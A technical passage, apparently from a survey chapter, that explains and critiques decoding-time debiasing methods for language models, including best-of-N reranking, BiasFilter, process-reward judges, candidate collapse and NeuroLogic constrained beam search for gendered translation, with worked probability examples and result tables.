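The methods in the last section need the model's next-word probabilities. Reranking can work with text alone, because it only chooses among finished candidates. In translation, the criterion was whether the gendered words agreed with the English pronoun. There is no criterion as easy to check in open conversation, so researchers compare the candidates with examples of good replies or have another model judge how fair they are. Returning the highest-scoring of N candidates is called best-of-N.

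Reranking can't return anything the model didn't write. If each candidate is acceptable with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n candidates is acceptable is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and n = 8, this probability is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single candidate. If the model writes the same text eight times, the probability stays at 10 percent. If it writes two different texts four times each, the probability is 19 percent.

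The chance of finding an acceptable candidate also depends on how p varies between prompts. Suppose p is 0.19 on half of the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, keeping the average at 0.1. Eight independent candidates then include an acceptable one 81 percent of the time on the easier prompts and 8 percent on the harder ones, an average of 45 percent. Reaching 57 percent on the harder prompts takes 84 candidates. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes this problem for tasks such as mathematics and programming. Training can limit a model to a few strategies, and on some prompts p becomes so small that no practical number of samples is enough.

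The program also has to recognise the acceptable candidate. If the candidates are code, it can run them to see whether they work, but there is no such test for fairness. If a fairness judge finds the acceptable candidate only 80 percent of the time, the 57 percent falls to 46 percent.

### Choosing the reply most like safe examples

Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, wanted chatbots to respond better to offensive messages. The survey that defined constrained next-token search describes their method as reranking replies by similarity to a safe example. They did propose that, but as an optional last step. The main method puts the examples in the prompt:

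1. The program searches a collection of conversations in which one person writes something offensive and another answers constructively. It retrieves up to ten, usually the ones most similar to the current conversation.
2. It places them before the current conversation, and the model writes a reply that tends to imitate them.
3. If reranking is on, the model writes several replies instead of one. The program calculates how similar each reply rⱼ is to each of the K examples d₁ … d_K and returns the reply with the highest average:

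r* = argmax (1/K) Σᵢ s(rⱼ, dᵢ), over the candidate replies rⱼ

The first two steps change the prompt without changing the decoder, so most of the paper's results are not about constrained search. The experiments tested OPT-6.7B, an open model from 2022, on DiaSafety, a set of messages that tend to provoke unsafe replies. A classifier rated 68.24 percent of the replies safe when the prompt had no examples and between 85.90 and 88.90 percent safe when it had ten, depending on the method for choosing them. The replies were about as varied with examples as without, measured by how much they overlapped with one another.

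The 85.90 percent figure is for randomly chosen examples, so most of the benefit came from including any safe examples at all. Meade and colleagues also shuffled the constructive answers in another data set so that they no longer matched the offensive messages, and the model's replies stayed about as safe. The model seems to pick up a general way of replying more than an argument against a particular prejudice.

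Human raters compared replies from the larger OPT-30B with and without ten examples, and mostly preferred those with examples. On ProsocialDialog, the collection that supplied the examples, they rated the replies with examples more prosocial in 71 percent of comparisons and less prosocial in 9 percent. But they found the replies without examples more engaging, by 46 to 35 percent. On DiaSafety, they preferred the replies with examples on both qualities.

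There is much less evidence for reranking itself. Meade and colleagues generated up to four candidate replies to each DiaSafety message with OPT-6.7B, and the share of safe replies rose consistently with the number of candidates. They plotted this gain without stating its size, and the human ratings didn't cover reranked replies.

The test also relied on the same dataset as the reranker. The classifier that rated the replies was trained on ProsocialDialog, and its training labels marked every constructive answer as safe. The reranker ranks replies higher when they resemble conversations from that dataset. Some improvement in the ratings was therefore likely even if the chosen replies were no better in any other way.

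Similarity to a safe example is a crude criterion. Suppose the safe example answers a sexist joke with "It's unfair to say that women are bad drivers," and the model generates two candidates, "It's unfair, but women are bad drivers" and "Who told you that?" The first shares far more words with the safe answer, although it endorses the stereotype. A good measure of meaning might rank them correctly, but each dᵢ in the formula is a whole conversation, including the offensive message, so a reply could score higher by repeating the insult. Comparing candidates only with the constructive answers would be an easy improvement.

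### Discarding biased drafts early

A reranker that waits for finished texts wastes effort when a text goes wrong near the start. Suppose a text has four segments, and each is acceptable with a probability of 0.5. A whole text is then acceptable about 6 percent of the time, and eight complete candidates include an acceptable one 40 percent of the time. Alternatively, the program could draw eight versions of the first segment, keep an acceptable one, draw eight continuations of it, and so on. That succeeds with a probability of (1 − 0.5⁸)⁴, or 98 percent, and the model writes the same number of tokens. (This assumes independent candidates and a judge that makes no mistakes.)

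Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFilter*, rerank partial texts by fairness during decoding. The decoder keeps N partial texts, samples several continuations of each, scores all of the results for fairness, and keeps the N with the highest scores. It repeats these steps and finally returns the highest-scoring text. For texts of up to 512 tokens, they scored the candidates every 128 tokens, with up to eight candidates at each step and a beam of four.

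The score comes from two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One is the ordinary copy, π_ref. The other, π, has had further training on pairs of replies to make the fairer reply in each pair more probable. The reward for a text y is

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ × log(π(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / π_ref(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁))

A token raises the reward if the fairness-trained copy assigns it a higher probability than the ordinary copy does. The weight wₖ is one divided by the length of the text so far, so later tokens count less. If the trained copy doubles the probability of the first token and halves that of the second, the reward is 0.69 − 0.69/2, or about 0.35. If it halves the first and doubles the second, the reward is about −0.35.

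Those weights heavily favour the opening. If the program applies the formula as printed, the first 128 tokens of a 512-token text carry about 80 percent of the total weight and the last 128 about 4 percent. This matters less when comparing two continuations of the same partial text, because their early tokens are identical. But when the openings differ, a text that ends with a stereotype could score higher than one that ends fairly because it starts better.

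The decoder compares candidates only with each other, so it keeps the best four even if all eight are biased. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a related method, Safe Beam Search, for a model that has learned to produce a special tag before unsafe content. At every step, the search drops the half of the beams most likely to lead to that tag, then ranks the rest by ordinary probability. BiasFilter instead ranks candidates by the fairness reward alone, so it relies on the sampled continuations already being fluent.

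To train the reward, Cheng and colleagues collected 30,000 replies from five models to prompts about age, gender, race and religion. GPT-4 scored each reply for bias from 0 to 99. They paired the most and least biased replies to each prompt, had GPT-4 score them again, and kept pairs at least 15 points apart. Human annotators then checked these pairs. The final set had 4,195 pairs.

The table gives results on CEB, a benchmark in which the model continues a text or replies to a message about a social group. The bias scores are averages over age, gender, race and religion, and lower is better.

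| Model | Bias score, continuation | Bias score, conversation | Perplexity, continuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.5 → 10.5 | 17.1 → 14.7 | 6.02 → 5.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.3 → 16.8 | 16.0 → 11.0 | 6.03 → 8.50 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.0 → 15.9 | 19.5 → 13.0 | 9.69 → 9.24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 → 8.9 | 13.4 → 9.5 | 10.98 → 7.90 |

The reductions are consistent, but GPT-4 produced these scores too, with the same instructions it had used to label the training data. The decoder was selecting texts that GPT-4 would rate favorably, and GPT-4 then rated them. The instructions reserve scores from 0 to 39 for neutral, unprejudiced text, and every average in the table, before and after, falls in that range. The averages can't show whether BiasFilter removed a few badly biased texts or made many harmless ones slightly blander.

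A separate classifier for regard, which measures how favourably a text portrays a group, gives some independent support. Average regard in the continuations rose by 0.03 to 0.10 on the four models, though a more favourable portrayal isn't necessarily fairer.

In multi-turn conversations, the results varied a lot with the task. When later questions referred back to a group indirectly, Mistral's share of biased answers fell from 83.6 to 16.4 percent. Llama 2's share stayed at 88.5 percent on a task that required answers in a fixed format. A rigid format may make all the candidates much the same, which would leave reranking with no better answer to choose, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

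BiasFilter mostly preserved fluency as measured by perplexity, the usual metric, with Mistral's continuations the main exception. But perplexity doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for three possible reasons, innate or external, why people often associate women with sewing. Without BiasFilter, Qwen explained that women are less suited to technical work. With it, Qwen said that biology should not dictate social roles and that people should follow their own interests. That answer avoids the sexism but doesn't give the three reasons. A history of who could enter which trades would have been a fair answer.

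BiasFilter also works with closed models, because the reward depends only on the text and the two Llama copies. It lowered GPT-4o's average bias score on continuations from 13.2 to 10.4. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method adds delay. With eight candidates at every step, the model writes about eight times as many tokens as the reader sees, and both Llama copies have to process them. On one GPU, segments of about 128 tokens best balanced speed and bias reduction. Shorter segments slowed generation, and longer ones gave the method too few chances to discard biased text. Raising the number of continuations per kept text from three to seven made little difference, although bias scores generally fell as the number rose towards 20.

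### Judging every word

Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, intervenes at every word. A process reward model is a model that scores the individual steps of a piece of work, such as the lines of a mathematical proof. Here each word is a step. The judge is GPT-4o-mini with instructions to score a word from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency, where 1 is best. A combined score weights the two:

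score = α × fairness + (1 − α) × fluency

During selection, α was 0.6. There are three ways of using the judge:

- In best-of-N, the model proposes several words and the program returns the one with the highest combined score.
- In critique-and-revise, the model proposes one word. If its fairness is below 0.8, the judge explains what is wrong, for example that the word implies surgeons must be men, and the model tries again. The program keeps the best word so far and stops after a set number of attempts.
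- In self-audit, the model checks its own word against a list of eight principles, such as not reinforcing gender stereotypes, and revises the word if it finds a violation.

The main experiment used 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences, each missing one word and written to invite stereotypes about gender, race, religion, disability, age, appearance, class or nationality. Best-of-N chose from eight candidates. The table gives the average fairness scores for the English sentences.

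| Model | Unmodified | Best-of-N | Critique-and-revise | Self-audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.522 | 0.573 | 0.916 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.557 | 0.521 | 0.920 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0.527 | 0.511 | 0.865 | 0.675 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.883 | 0.653 |

Critique-and-revise also won in Urdu, with scores between 0.836 and 0.915. In both languages its fluency scores were higher than the unmodified model's.

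It succeeds partly because a critique gets around the basic limit on reranking. Generating more candidates raises n, but a useful critique raises p, because it changes the prompt to tell the model what to avoid. The scores are also high because the program keeps asking for revisions until the judge gives a fairness score of at least 0.8, and the reported result is that same judge's score. An average near 0.9 therefore shows that the models can use the critique to score well with GPT-4o-mini, not that people would find the revised text fair. Raheem collected no human ratings, and in the first row GPT-4o-mini was also judging its own output.

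Self-audit depends on how well a model can criticise itself, and Llama barely improved. Raheem presents it as a method for developers who can't call an external judge. But the algorithm replaces the original word with a revision only if the judge gives the revision a higher score, so the results don't show how self-audit would perform without the judge.

### Candidate collapse

Best-of-N lowered the English fairness scores of all three small models. Raheem attributes this to candidate collapse, in which a model proposes nearly the same word every time and leaves the judge with nothing to choose from.

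Collapse explains why best-of-N didn't help, but not why it made results worse, since eight copies of a word should score the same as one. Llama's fluency score also fell, from 0.960 to 0.938, so fairness wasn't lost in exchange for better fluency. Perhaps the eight samples sometimes missed the model's most probable word, or the judge scored the same word inconsistently. With only 100 sentences, the drop of 0.036 could also be chance.

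Raheem expects newer small models to do better, but that may be too optimistic, because collapse seems to come partly from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter assistant model collapsed just as badly as a 3-billion-parameter one from the same family. On the typical prompt, all of the larger model's samples fell into a single cluster. The comparison used only 20 prompts, but *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites similar findings for frontier models, whose outputs remain much less varied than people's, especially after extensive alignment training.

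Raising the temperature to get more varied samples worked poorly in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*. At a temperature of 1.5, the samples varied enough that choosing among them by vote raised quality by 0.17 points, but the higher temperature itself lowered it by 0.81, leaving the result 0.64 points worse than taking one sample at the default setting. A critique avoids this trade-off because it pushes the model in a particular direction instead of making every choice more random.

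A developer can check for collapse before adding a judge. In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, Zhang and Li (2026) used four features of a model's samples, such as how often they agree and how diverse they are, to predict which models would gain most from best-of-N. The features came from one round of sampling on questions with known answers, and the predictions reached a rank correlation of 0.90. They tested the method on mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong. A fairness version would need human labels in place of known answers, but counting how many of the eight candidates differ takes almost no compute.

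Developers who can see the model's probabilities can take the eight most probable next tokens from a single forward pass instead of sampling eight times. These tokens are always distinct and always include the model's first choice. Raheem recommends this version because it takes less compute, but the open-ended experiments used a separate request for each candidate. The single-pass version might well suffer less from collapse. However, some of its candidates would be close synonyms or word fragments, and a judge can't tell much about the fairness of a fragment such as "mor".

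### Longer text and the cost of judging

Raheem also had the models write 20 words for each of ten English prompts, with the judge checking every word. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with critique-and-revise or self-audit, and its fluency stayed above 0.78. The small models' fluency dropped sharply, with Llama's falling as low as 0.14 under best-of-N. Stopping after each word seems to keep a weak model from planning a sentence, and replacing some of the words seems to disrupt it further. Raheem suggests judging whole sentences or paragraphs instead. BiasFilter's 128-token segments are closer to that, and its small models stayed fluent, but the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

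Most words in a text can't plausibly be biased, so judging all of them is wasteful. Raheem added a gate that asks the model, after each proposed word, whether that word could reinforce a stereotype in this context. Only a "yes" sets off the full procedure. If the gate fires on a share φ of the words and the procedure then adds Δ generator passes, the expected number per word is

2 + φ × Δ

Each word takes one pass to propose it and another to answer the gate's question. With Δ = 2, a gate that fires on 13 percent of words, as GPT-4o-mini's did, gives 2.26 passes per word. Gemma's fired on 95.5 percent, which would give 3.91. Qwen's rate was 6.5 percent and Llama's was 19.5 percent. A low rate means fewer passes, but it doesn't show that the gate caught the right words. Raheem calls Qwen's gate well calibrated based on its firing rate, but a gate that missed most of the bias would also have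 a low rate.

The study counts the passes by the writing model and by the judge separately, since one might run on a phone and the other in a data centre. These are the figures per word for GPT-4o-mini on the ten prompts:

| Method | Generator passes, no gate | Generator passes, gate | Judge passes, no gate | Judge passes, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 1.00 | – | 0 | – |
| Best-of-N, three candidates | 3.00 | 2.39 | 1.65 | 0.19 |
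| Critique-and-revise | 1.08 | 2.21 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| Self-audit | 2.65 | 2.72 | 1.40 | 0.32 |

For best-of-N, the gate saves both generator and judge passes. For critique-and-revise, it doubles the generator's work, because the model was revising only about 8 percent of the words and the gate adds a query for every word. The total rises from 2.23 to 2.72 passes. The gate would still make sense if judge calls were much slower or more expensive than the generator's own passes. It also reduced the improvement in fairness.

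These ratios understate the actual computation because they count a whole written critique as one pass. A model runs a forward pass for every token it writes, so a 20-token critique takes about 20 passes. Taking best-of-N candidates from a single pass would reduce the generator's figure from 3.00 to 1.00, the same as the unmodified model's, but the judge would still have to score them.

### Whether "her" is fairer than "him"

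One of the ten prompts describes a new lead surgeon entering an operating room and ends with "all the nurses immediately looked to". GPT-4o-mini continued with "him for guidance", and the judge gave the text a fairness score of 0.30. Critique-and-revise produced "her for guidance", which scored 1.00, as did a version that began with "them". The rest of each continuation is about guidance, confidence and following instructions, so the pronoun almost certainly explains the difference in scores.

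The prompt doesn't give the surgeon's gender, and some surgeons are men, so a single sentence about a male surgeon isn't unfair. Always writing "him" could be unfair, but the judge can't detect that pattern because it scores one output at a time. The two fairness criteria from the first section, equal probabilities and a match with reference data, apply to patterns across many outputs. Both allow many sentences with "him", but this judge would mark down every one of them.

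Selecting among candidates turns the judge's preference into a new bias. Suppose a model writes "him" 80 percent of the time and "her" 20 percent. By the formula at the start of this section, at least one of eight independent candidates will contain "her" 83 percent of the time. If the program always picks a candidate with "her" when there is one, the share of outputs with "her" rises from 20 to 83 percent. CAFIE's adjustment to next-word probabilities could overcorrect similarly.

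Reversing the stereotype on purpose can be justified. A publisher of children's books about careers might want a higher proportion of female surgeons than there is in the real workforce, to make up for older books that had none. That is reasonable, but the developer should state that it is an editorial choice, because a user who asks for a realistic story may want something else. If the aim is only to avoid assuming a gender, "them" is the better answer, although a reader might take it as plural in this sentence. A coin flip between "him" and "her" would achieve balance without a judge.

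Swapping the roles would show what the judge is rewarding. If it scores "her" higher for a surgeon and "him" higher for a nurse, it is rewarding any departure from the stereotype, and a decoder that follows it will make surgeons female and nurses male. If it scores "her" higher for both, it favours women.

Several of the other prompts pose a different problem, because someone in them may be about to show prejudice. In one, a young Black man in a hoodie enters an expensive shop, and the model must complete what the security guard "immediately" does. A continuation in which the guard follows him around depicts discrimination without approving of it, and a novelist might want that. A judge that scores a friendly guard higher would remove the discrimination from the story, much as AMBEDKAR removed the complaint about caste. In this part of the experiment, the judge also scored the prompt and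 continuation together, so some of the low scores may reflect the situation in the prompt rather than the model's continuation.

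## Logical rules as penalties in beam search

A logical rule lists phrases that a text must or must not contain, so anyone can check whether a text obeys it. It is much narrower than a fairness judge, which can respond to tone and meaning but whose rewards nobody can predict exactly. Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NEUROLOGIC DECODING*, developed a beam search that follows such rules as the model writes. One of their four test tasks was gender in machine translation. The others were writing sentences from keywords, writing recipes from ingredient lists, and answering questions about hotels and restaurants.

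### Turning a rule into a formula

NeuroLogic builds its rules from the predicate D(a, y), which is true if phrase a occurs in text y:

D(a, y) ≡ ∃i such that y[i : i + |a|] = a

Here |a| is the number of tokens in the phrase, so D is true if some run of |a| tokens in the text matches the phrase exactly. The negation, ¬D(a, y), is a ban on the phrase. Requirements and bans joined by "or" (∨) make a clause, and clauses joined by "and" (∧) make a rule. Logicians call this arrangement conjunctive normal form. For example, a recipe that must mention onions, at least under the general name "vegetables", and must not mention pork has the rule

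(D(onions, y) ∨ D(vegetables, y)) ∧ ¬D(pork, y)

The rules that Lu and colleagues describe as predicate logic need only propositional logic, because each quantifier ("for every" or "there exists") covers a list written in advance. "For every woman in the sentence, use the feminine noun" becomes D(Entwicklerin, y) ∧ D(Designerin, y) if the women are a developer and a designer. "Some form of the verb 'run' occurs" becomes D(run, y) ∨ D(runs, y) ∨ D(ran, y) ∨ D(running, y). A rule about every insult that people might invent can't be expanded this way, because nobody can list them all.

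Any propositional formula has an equivalent in conjunctive normal form, but the equivalent can be much longer. Suppose a Spanish translation must contain either "la secretaria" and "enojada" or "el secretario" and "enojado". That choice between two pairs takes four clauses:

(D(la secretaria) ∨ D(el secretario)) ∧ (D(la secretaria) ∨ D(enojado)) ∧ (D(enojada) ∨ D(el secretario)) ∧ (D(enojada) ∨ D(enojado))

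A choice among n pairs takes 2ⁿ clauses. Most of the rules in the experiments are simple enough to avoid this problem.

The decoder then looks for a text that is probable and breaks few clauses:

ŷ = argmax P(y | x) − λ′ × Σⱼ (1 − Cⱼ)

Cⱼ is 1 if the text satisfies clause j and 0 if it doesn't, so each broken clause adds a penalty of λ′. Checking every possible text would take far too long, so NeuroLogic uses a modified beam search to find a good one.

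### How the search keeps track of clauses

A partial text may break a clause now and satisfy it later, or the reverse. NeuroLogic therefore gives each clause one of four states:

| State | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Unsatisfied, reversible | The text can still satisfy the clause by adding a required phrase |
| Unsatisfied, irreversible | The clause contains only bans, and the text has broken all of them |
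| Satisfied, reversible | The clause holds only because some banned phrase hasn't appeared yet |
| Satisfied, irreversible | A required phrase has appeared |

Some German publishers write "Ärztinnen und Ärzte" to mention both female and male doctors. A clause that allows "Ärzte" only alongside "Ärztinnen" is ¬D(Ärzte, y) ∨ D(Ärztinnen, y). The clause starts out reversibly satisfied. If the decoder writes "Ärzte", it becomes reversibly unsatisfied, and if "Ärztinnen" follows, it becomes irreversibly satisfied. Under a plain ban on "Ärzte", the first use of the word would violate the clause irreversibly.

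At each step, the search works as follows:

1. The decoder extends each of the k partial texts in the beam with every token in the vocabulary and updates the clause states.
2. In the pruning step, it discards every candidate with an irreversibly broken clause. From the rest, it keeps those that rank in the top α for probability and the top β for the number of satisfied clauses.
3. In the grouping step, it puts candidates together if they have irreversibly satisfied the same set of clauses.
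4. In the selecting step, it ranks the candidates within each group by the score below. It then takes the best from each group in turn, starting with the group that has the highest score, until it has k.

s = P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + λ × max(|â| / |a|)

The second term gives partial credit for starting a required phrase. Here, â is the part of phrase a that appears at the end of the text so far, and the maximum is over the phrases that could still satisfy an unsatisfied clause. If the rule requires "apple tree" and the text ends in "apple", the fraction is one half. With λ at 0.1, as in the paper's illustration, this adds 0.05 to the candidate's score.

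When the search is over, the decoder looks at the texts that satisfy the most clauses and returns the one with the highest score.

Grouping keeps the beam from filling up with texts that satisfy the easy requirements but not yet the hard ones. If a rule contains only bans, no candidate can irreversibly satisfy a clause, so all the candidates fall into one group and none receives partial credit. In that case, NeuroLogic does little more than a beam search with a blocklist. Its advantage over the word filters described earlier is that it can require words.

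### A German translation

Take the sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", where "she" is the developer. German has "Entwickler" for a male developer and "Entwicklerin" for a female one, so the rule is

D(Entwicklerin, y) ∧ ¬D(Entwickler, y)

Suppose that the beam holds two texts, that each German word is one token, and that the model has given "Der" a probability of 0.70 and "Die" 0.20 as the first word. These are the most important candidates at the second step, with made-up probabilities for the two words together:

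| Candidate | Probability | Requires "Entwicklerin" | Bans "Entwickler" | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Der Entwickler | 0.63 | Unsatisfied, reversible | Unsatisfied, irreversible | Discarded |
| Die Entwicklerin | 0.16 | Satisfied, irreversible | Satisfied, reversible | Kept |
| Der Programmierer | 0.06 | Unsatisfied, reversible | Satisfied, reversible | Kept |

"Der Programmierer" ("the programmer") stays in the beam because it is the best candidate in its group. The ban does not cover this masculine synonym, so the requirement to include "Entwicklerin" has to rule it out. If the finished text never adds "Entwicklerin", it satisfies only one clause and loses to "Die Entwicklerin stritt mit dem Designer, weil ihr der Entwurf nicht gefiel", which satisfies both.

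The rule covers only the noun, so it would also accept "weil ihm der Entwurf nicht gefiel", where "ihm" makes the person who disliked the design a man. The translation also makes the designer masculine ("dem Designer"), although the English doesn't give the designer's gender, and the rule has no clause about that.

The good result also depended on "Die" staying in the beam after the first step. If the beam had held only one text, the search would have kept "Der" and might then have written "Der Entwicklerin", which has the wrong article for the subject of a sentence. *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages* (2021) gives a similar example of a Czech translation that contains the required adjective but should have used its comparative form.

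### When the banned word is part of the required one

If a program compared letters, no text could satisfy a rule that requires "Entwicklerin" and bans "Entwickler", because the required word contains the banned one. NeuroLogic's predicate compares tokens instead, so the result depends on how the tokeniser splits words.

Some tokenisers mark the pieces that don't finish a word. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of "thoughtful", which becomes "thou@@" and "ghtful". With this system, "Entwicklerin" might become "Entwickler@@" and "in". The complete word "Entwickler" has no marker, so it is a different token and there is no conflict.

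Other tokenisers mark only where a word starts. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) uses one that splits "decoding" into "_deco" and "ding". With that system, "Entwicklerin" might become "_Entwickler" and "in", and the first piece would be identical to the banned word. Pruning would discard the candidate before the search could add "in".

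Lu and colleagues give no rule for word boundaries. German forms many feminine job titles by adding "-in" to the masculine form, but their accuracy in German was above 90 percent, so the implementation must have avoided the conflict between the two forms in most cases, perhaps because of the tokeniser.

A safe solution is to wait until the word is complete. The ban on "Entwickler" would stay reversible for one more step and would be broken only if the next token started a new word or added punctuation. *Don't Say It!* (2026), which has language models play the word-guessing game Taboo in Italian, describes both approaches. One version blocks, throughout the text, every token that shares a prefix with a forbidden stem or dictionary form. The other lets the model finish each word and then checks it. If the forbidden phrase is "per la miseria", the second version leaves the ordinary words "per"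 and "la" available. Both versions match stems as well as whole words, which would be a mistake for gender because "Entwickler" and "Entwicklerin" are so closely related. A gender rule needs a list of exact masculine forms, including "Entwicklers" and "Entwicklern".

An incomplete list can make a ban much weaker than it looks. Jon and colleagues trained an English–Czech model to avoid banned words supplied with each sentence. Only 9 percent of the banned words still appeared in exactly the banned form, but 34 percent appeared in some form. When they trained a model on stems instead, the gap narrowed but both figures rose, to 22 and 39 percent. In another of their examples, an added quotation mark changed how the tokeniser split the banned word, and the word appeared in the translation. These failures come from a trained model, not from NeuroLogic, but a search that looks for one exact sequence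 of tokens also misses other forms of a word and other ways of splitting it.

Required words have a related problem, since a model can often write the same string with different tokens. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) gives an example with two pieces of code, foo(123) and bar(456). The model gives foo(123) a score of 0.4 when it is split into tokens one way and 0.2 when it is split another way, while bar(456) scores 0.3. If the program accepts only the second split of foo(123), bar(456) ranks first instead. A rule that accepts only one way of splitting "Entwicklerin" could likewise make a good translation look improbable.

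### Whether the penalty is soft

As the first section noted, surveys disagree about whether this kind of search imposes soft or hard constraints. Both descriptions have some basis in the method. The constraints behave as soft ones in that the objective subtracts a penalty for each broken clause, so a text can reach the end without a required word and still be the best one available.

A simple ban behaves like a hard constraint because the first banned phrase breaks its clause irreversibly, and pruning then removes the candidate however probable it is. In the objective, P(y | x) lies between 0 and 1, so if λ′ is above 1, no gain in probability can make up for an extra broken clause. The final candidate is also chosen first by the number of satisfied clauses and then by score.

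Jon and colleagues also tested a truly soft penalty, which lowers a banned word's logit by a fixed amount. They translated 50 English sentences into Czech, then banned nearly all the content words of each translation to force a paraphrase. With a penalty of 3, which makes a word about 20 times less likely relative to the others, 30 percent of the banned words still appeared and BLEU fell from 46.5 to 26.8. With a penalty of 0.5, 73 percent appeared and BLEU was 46.0. Banning almost every content word is an extreme test, but it shows a trade-off between suppressing words and preserving translation quality that NeuroLogic doesn't offer. NeuroLogic's behaviour makes sense for a slur that should never appear, but a soft penalty would be better for a word that is offensive only in some contexts, because the model could still use it where it is the obvious choice.

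### Earlier searches for required words

Before NeuroLogic, Anderson and colleagues (2017) introduced constrained beam search, which can also require words in the output. It keeps a separate beam for each possible set of satisfied requirements, so C requirements need 2^C beams.

Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, reduced the number of texts to extend at each step by keeping one beam for each number of requirement tokens already written. Texts that have satisfied different requirements share a beam if they contain the same number of these tokens. With four one-token requirements and ten texts per beam, grid beam search extends 50 texts at each step, while constrained beam search extends 160. With ten such requirements, the numbers are 110 and 10,240.

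Post and Vilar's dynamic beam allocation keeps one beam of fixed size and divides its places among partial texts according to how many required tokens they contain. In both examples, it extends ten texts at each step, however many words the user requires. The fixed size matters because a tokeniser can split one required word into several tokens, each of which counts as a requirement. In Post and Vilar's tests on English-to-German translation, four randomly chosen words came to 5.4 tokens on average. The decoder can't end a sentence until it has written all the required words, so the requirements are hard constraints.

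Even with a fixed beam size, constraints slow decoding and can lower translation quality. Post and Vilar's decoder took about three times as long as an unconstrained one. With four random words required and a beam of five, quality fell below the unconstrained baseline, even though the words came from the reference translations. Forcing in a word that doesn't fit can also ruin the sentence. When Post and Vilar required "weak" in a German–English translation about a high-ranking member from Berlin, the result began "One weak point was to have been". Hu, Khayrallah and colleagues later increased throughput fivefold by processing sentences in batches (*Improved Lexically Constrained Decoding for Translation and Monolingual Rewriting*).

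CommonGen provides a direct comparison of these methods. In each task, the model receives a few everyday words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and must write a plausible sentence that uses all of them. Coverage is the percentage of the required words that appear in the output in any inflected form. The table shows results for GPT-2 after training on CommonGen. N is the length of the text, and the human ratings are overall scores out of 3 for 100 examples.

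| Method | Calls to the model | BLEU-4 | Coverage | Human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary beam search | Nk | 24.7 | 82.2% | – |
| Constrained beam search | Nk × 2^C | 20.6 | 97.6% | 2.23 |
| Grid beam search | NkC | 18.4 | 97.4% | 2.01 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | Nk | 18.7 | 97.5% | 2.15 |
| NeuroLogic | Nk | 26.7 | 97.7% | 2.50 |
| NeuroLogic with greedy lookahead | Nk plus lookahead | 28.2 | 97.8% | 2.59 |

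The first row comes from the NeuroLogic paper. The others come from *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the lookahead version. The two papers' scores for the older methods don't match exactly. For example, the earlier paper reports a BLEU-4 score of 16.8 for grid beam search. But in both papers, the older methods include nearly all the required words while lowering the quality of the text, and NeuroLogic improves on ordinary beam search in both word coverage and quality.

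All the constrained methods reach only about 97 or 98 percent coverage, even dynamic beam allocation, which can't finish without the required words. The missing 2 or 3 percent may therefore come from the program that reduces words to their dictionary forms, and the differences in coverage between these methods are too small to matter.

Lu and colleagues attribute NeuroLogic's better sentences to its grouping step. Grid beam search and dynamic beam allocation group texts by how many requirements they have satisfied, which can fill the beam with similar texts. The rules may also explain part of the difference. Given the words "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", grid beam search wrote "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape", while NeuroLogic described a dog "running and chewing on a ball in its mouth". NeuroLogic's clauses accept any form of "run", but most of the earlier methods can't offer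 a choice of forms.

NeuroLogic also helps a model much less if it is already good at following instructions. Coverage rose from 82.2 to 97.7 percent for GPT-2, but only from 95.0 to 98.7 percent for BART, a stronger model for this task. For a GPT-2 that had never seen the task or the required words, coverage rose from 8.3 to 96.0 percent.

The recipe test is closer to what a developer would need for bias, because it combines requirements with a long list of bans. The rule required every ingredient on the user's list and banned every other known ingredient. NeuroLogic cut invented ingredients from 14.3 percent of the number on the list to 0.6 percent, and it raised BLEU-4 from 12.0 to 13.8. Dynamic beam allocation reached 1.15 percent with a BLEU-4 of 8.8. Pruning should have removed every banned phrase, so the remaining 0.6 percent probably came from forms or names that weren't in the ban.

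### Looking ahead

NeuroLogic scores a candidate on what it has already written, and this can eliminate the right text early, as nearly happened with "Die" in the German example. The lookahead version also estimates how easily each candidate could satisfy a requirement in the next few tokens. A\* is a classic search algorithm that adds an estimate of the remaining cost to the cost so far, and this version borrows the idea. Its score is

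f = log p(y₁ … yₜ | x) + λ₁ × max(|â| / |a|) + λ₂ × max log p(a)

where p(a) is the model's highest probability for the required phrase a at any position in the next ℓ tokens. In the simplest version, the decoder gets these probabilities by continuing the text greedily for ℓ tokens.

Suppose "Entwicklerin" has a probability of 0.80 right after "Die", and never more than 0.01 in the first few tokens after "Der". Without lookahead, "Der" scores log 0.70, or −0.36, and "Die" scores log 0.20, or −1.61. If λ₂ is 0.5, lookahead changes the scores to −2.66 for "Der" and −1.72 for "Die". "Die" now ranks first, so even a beam of one would keep it.

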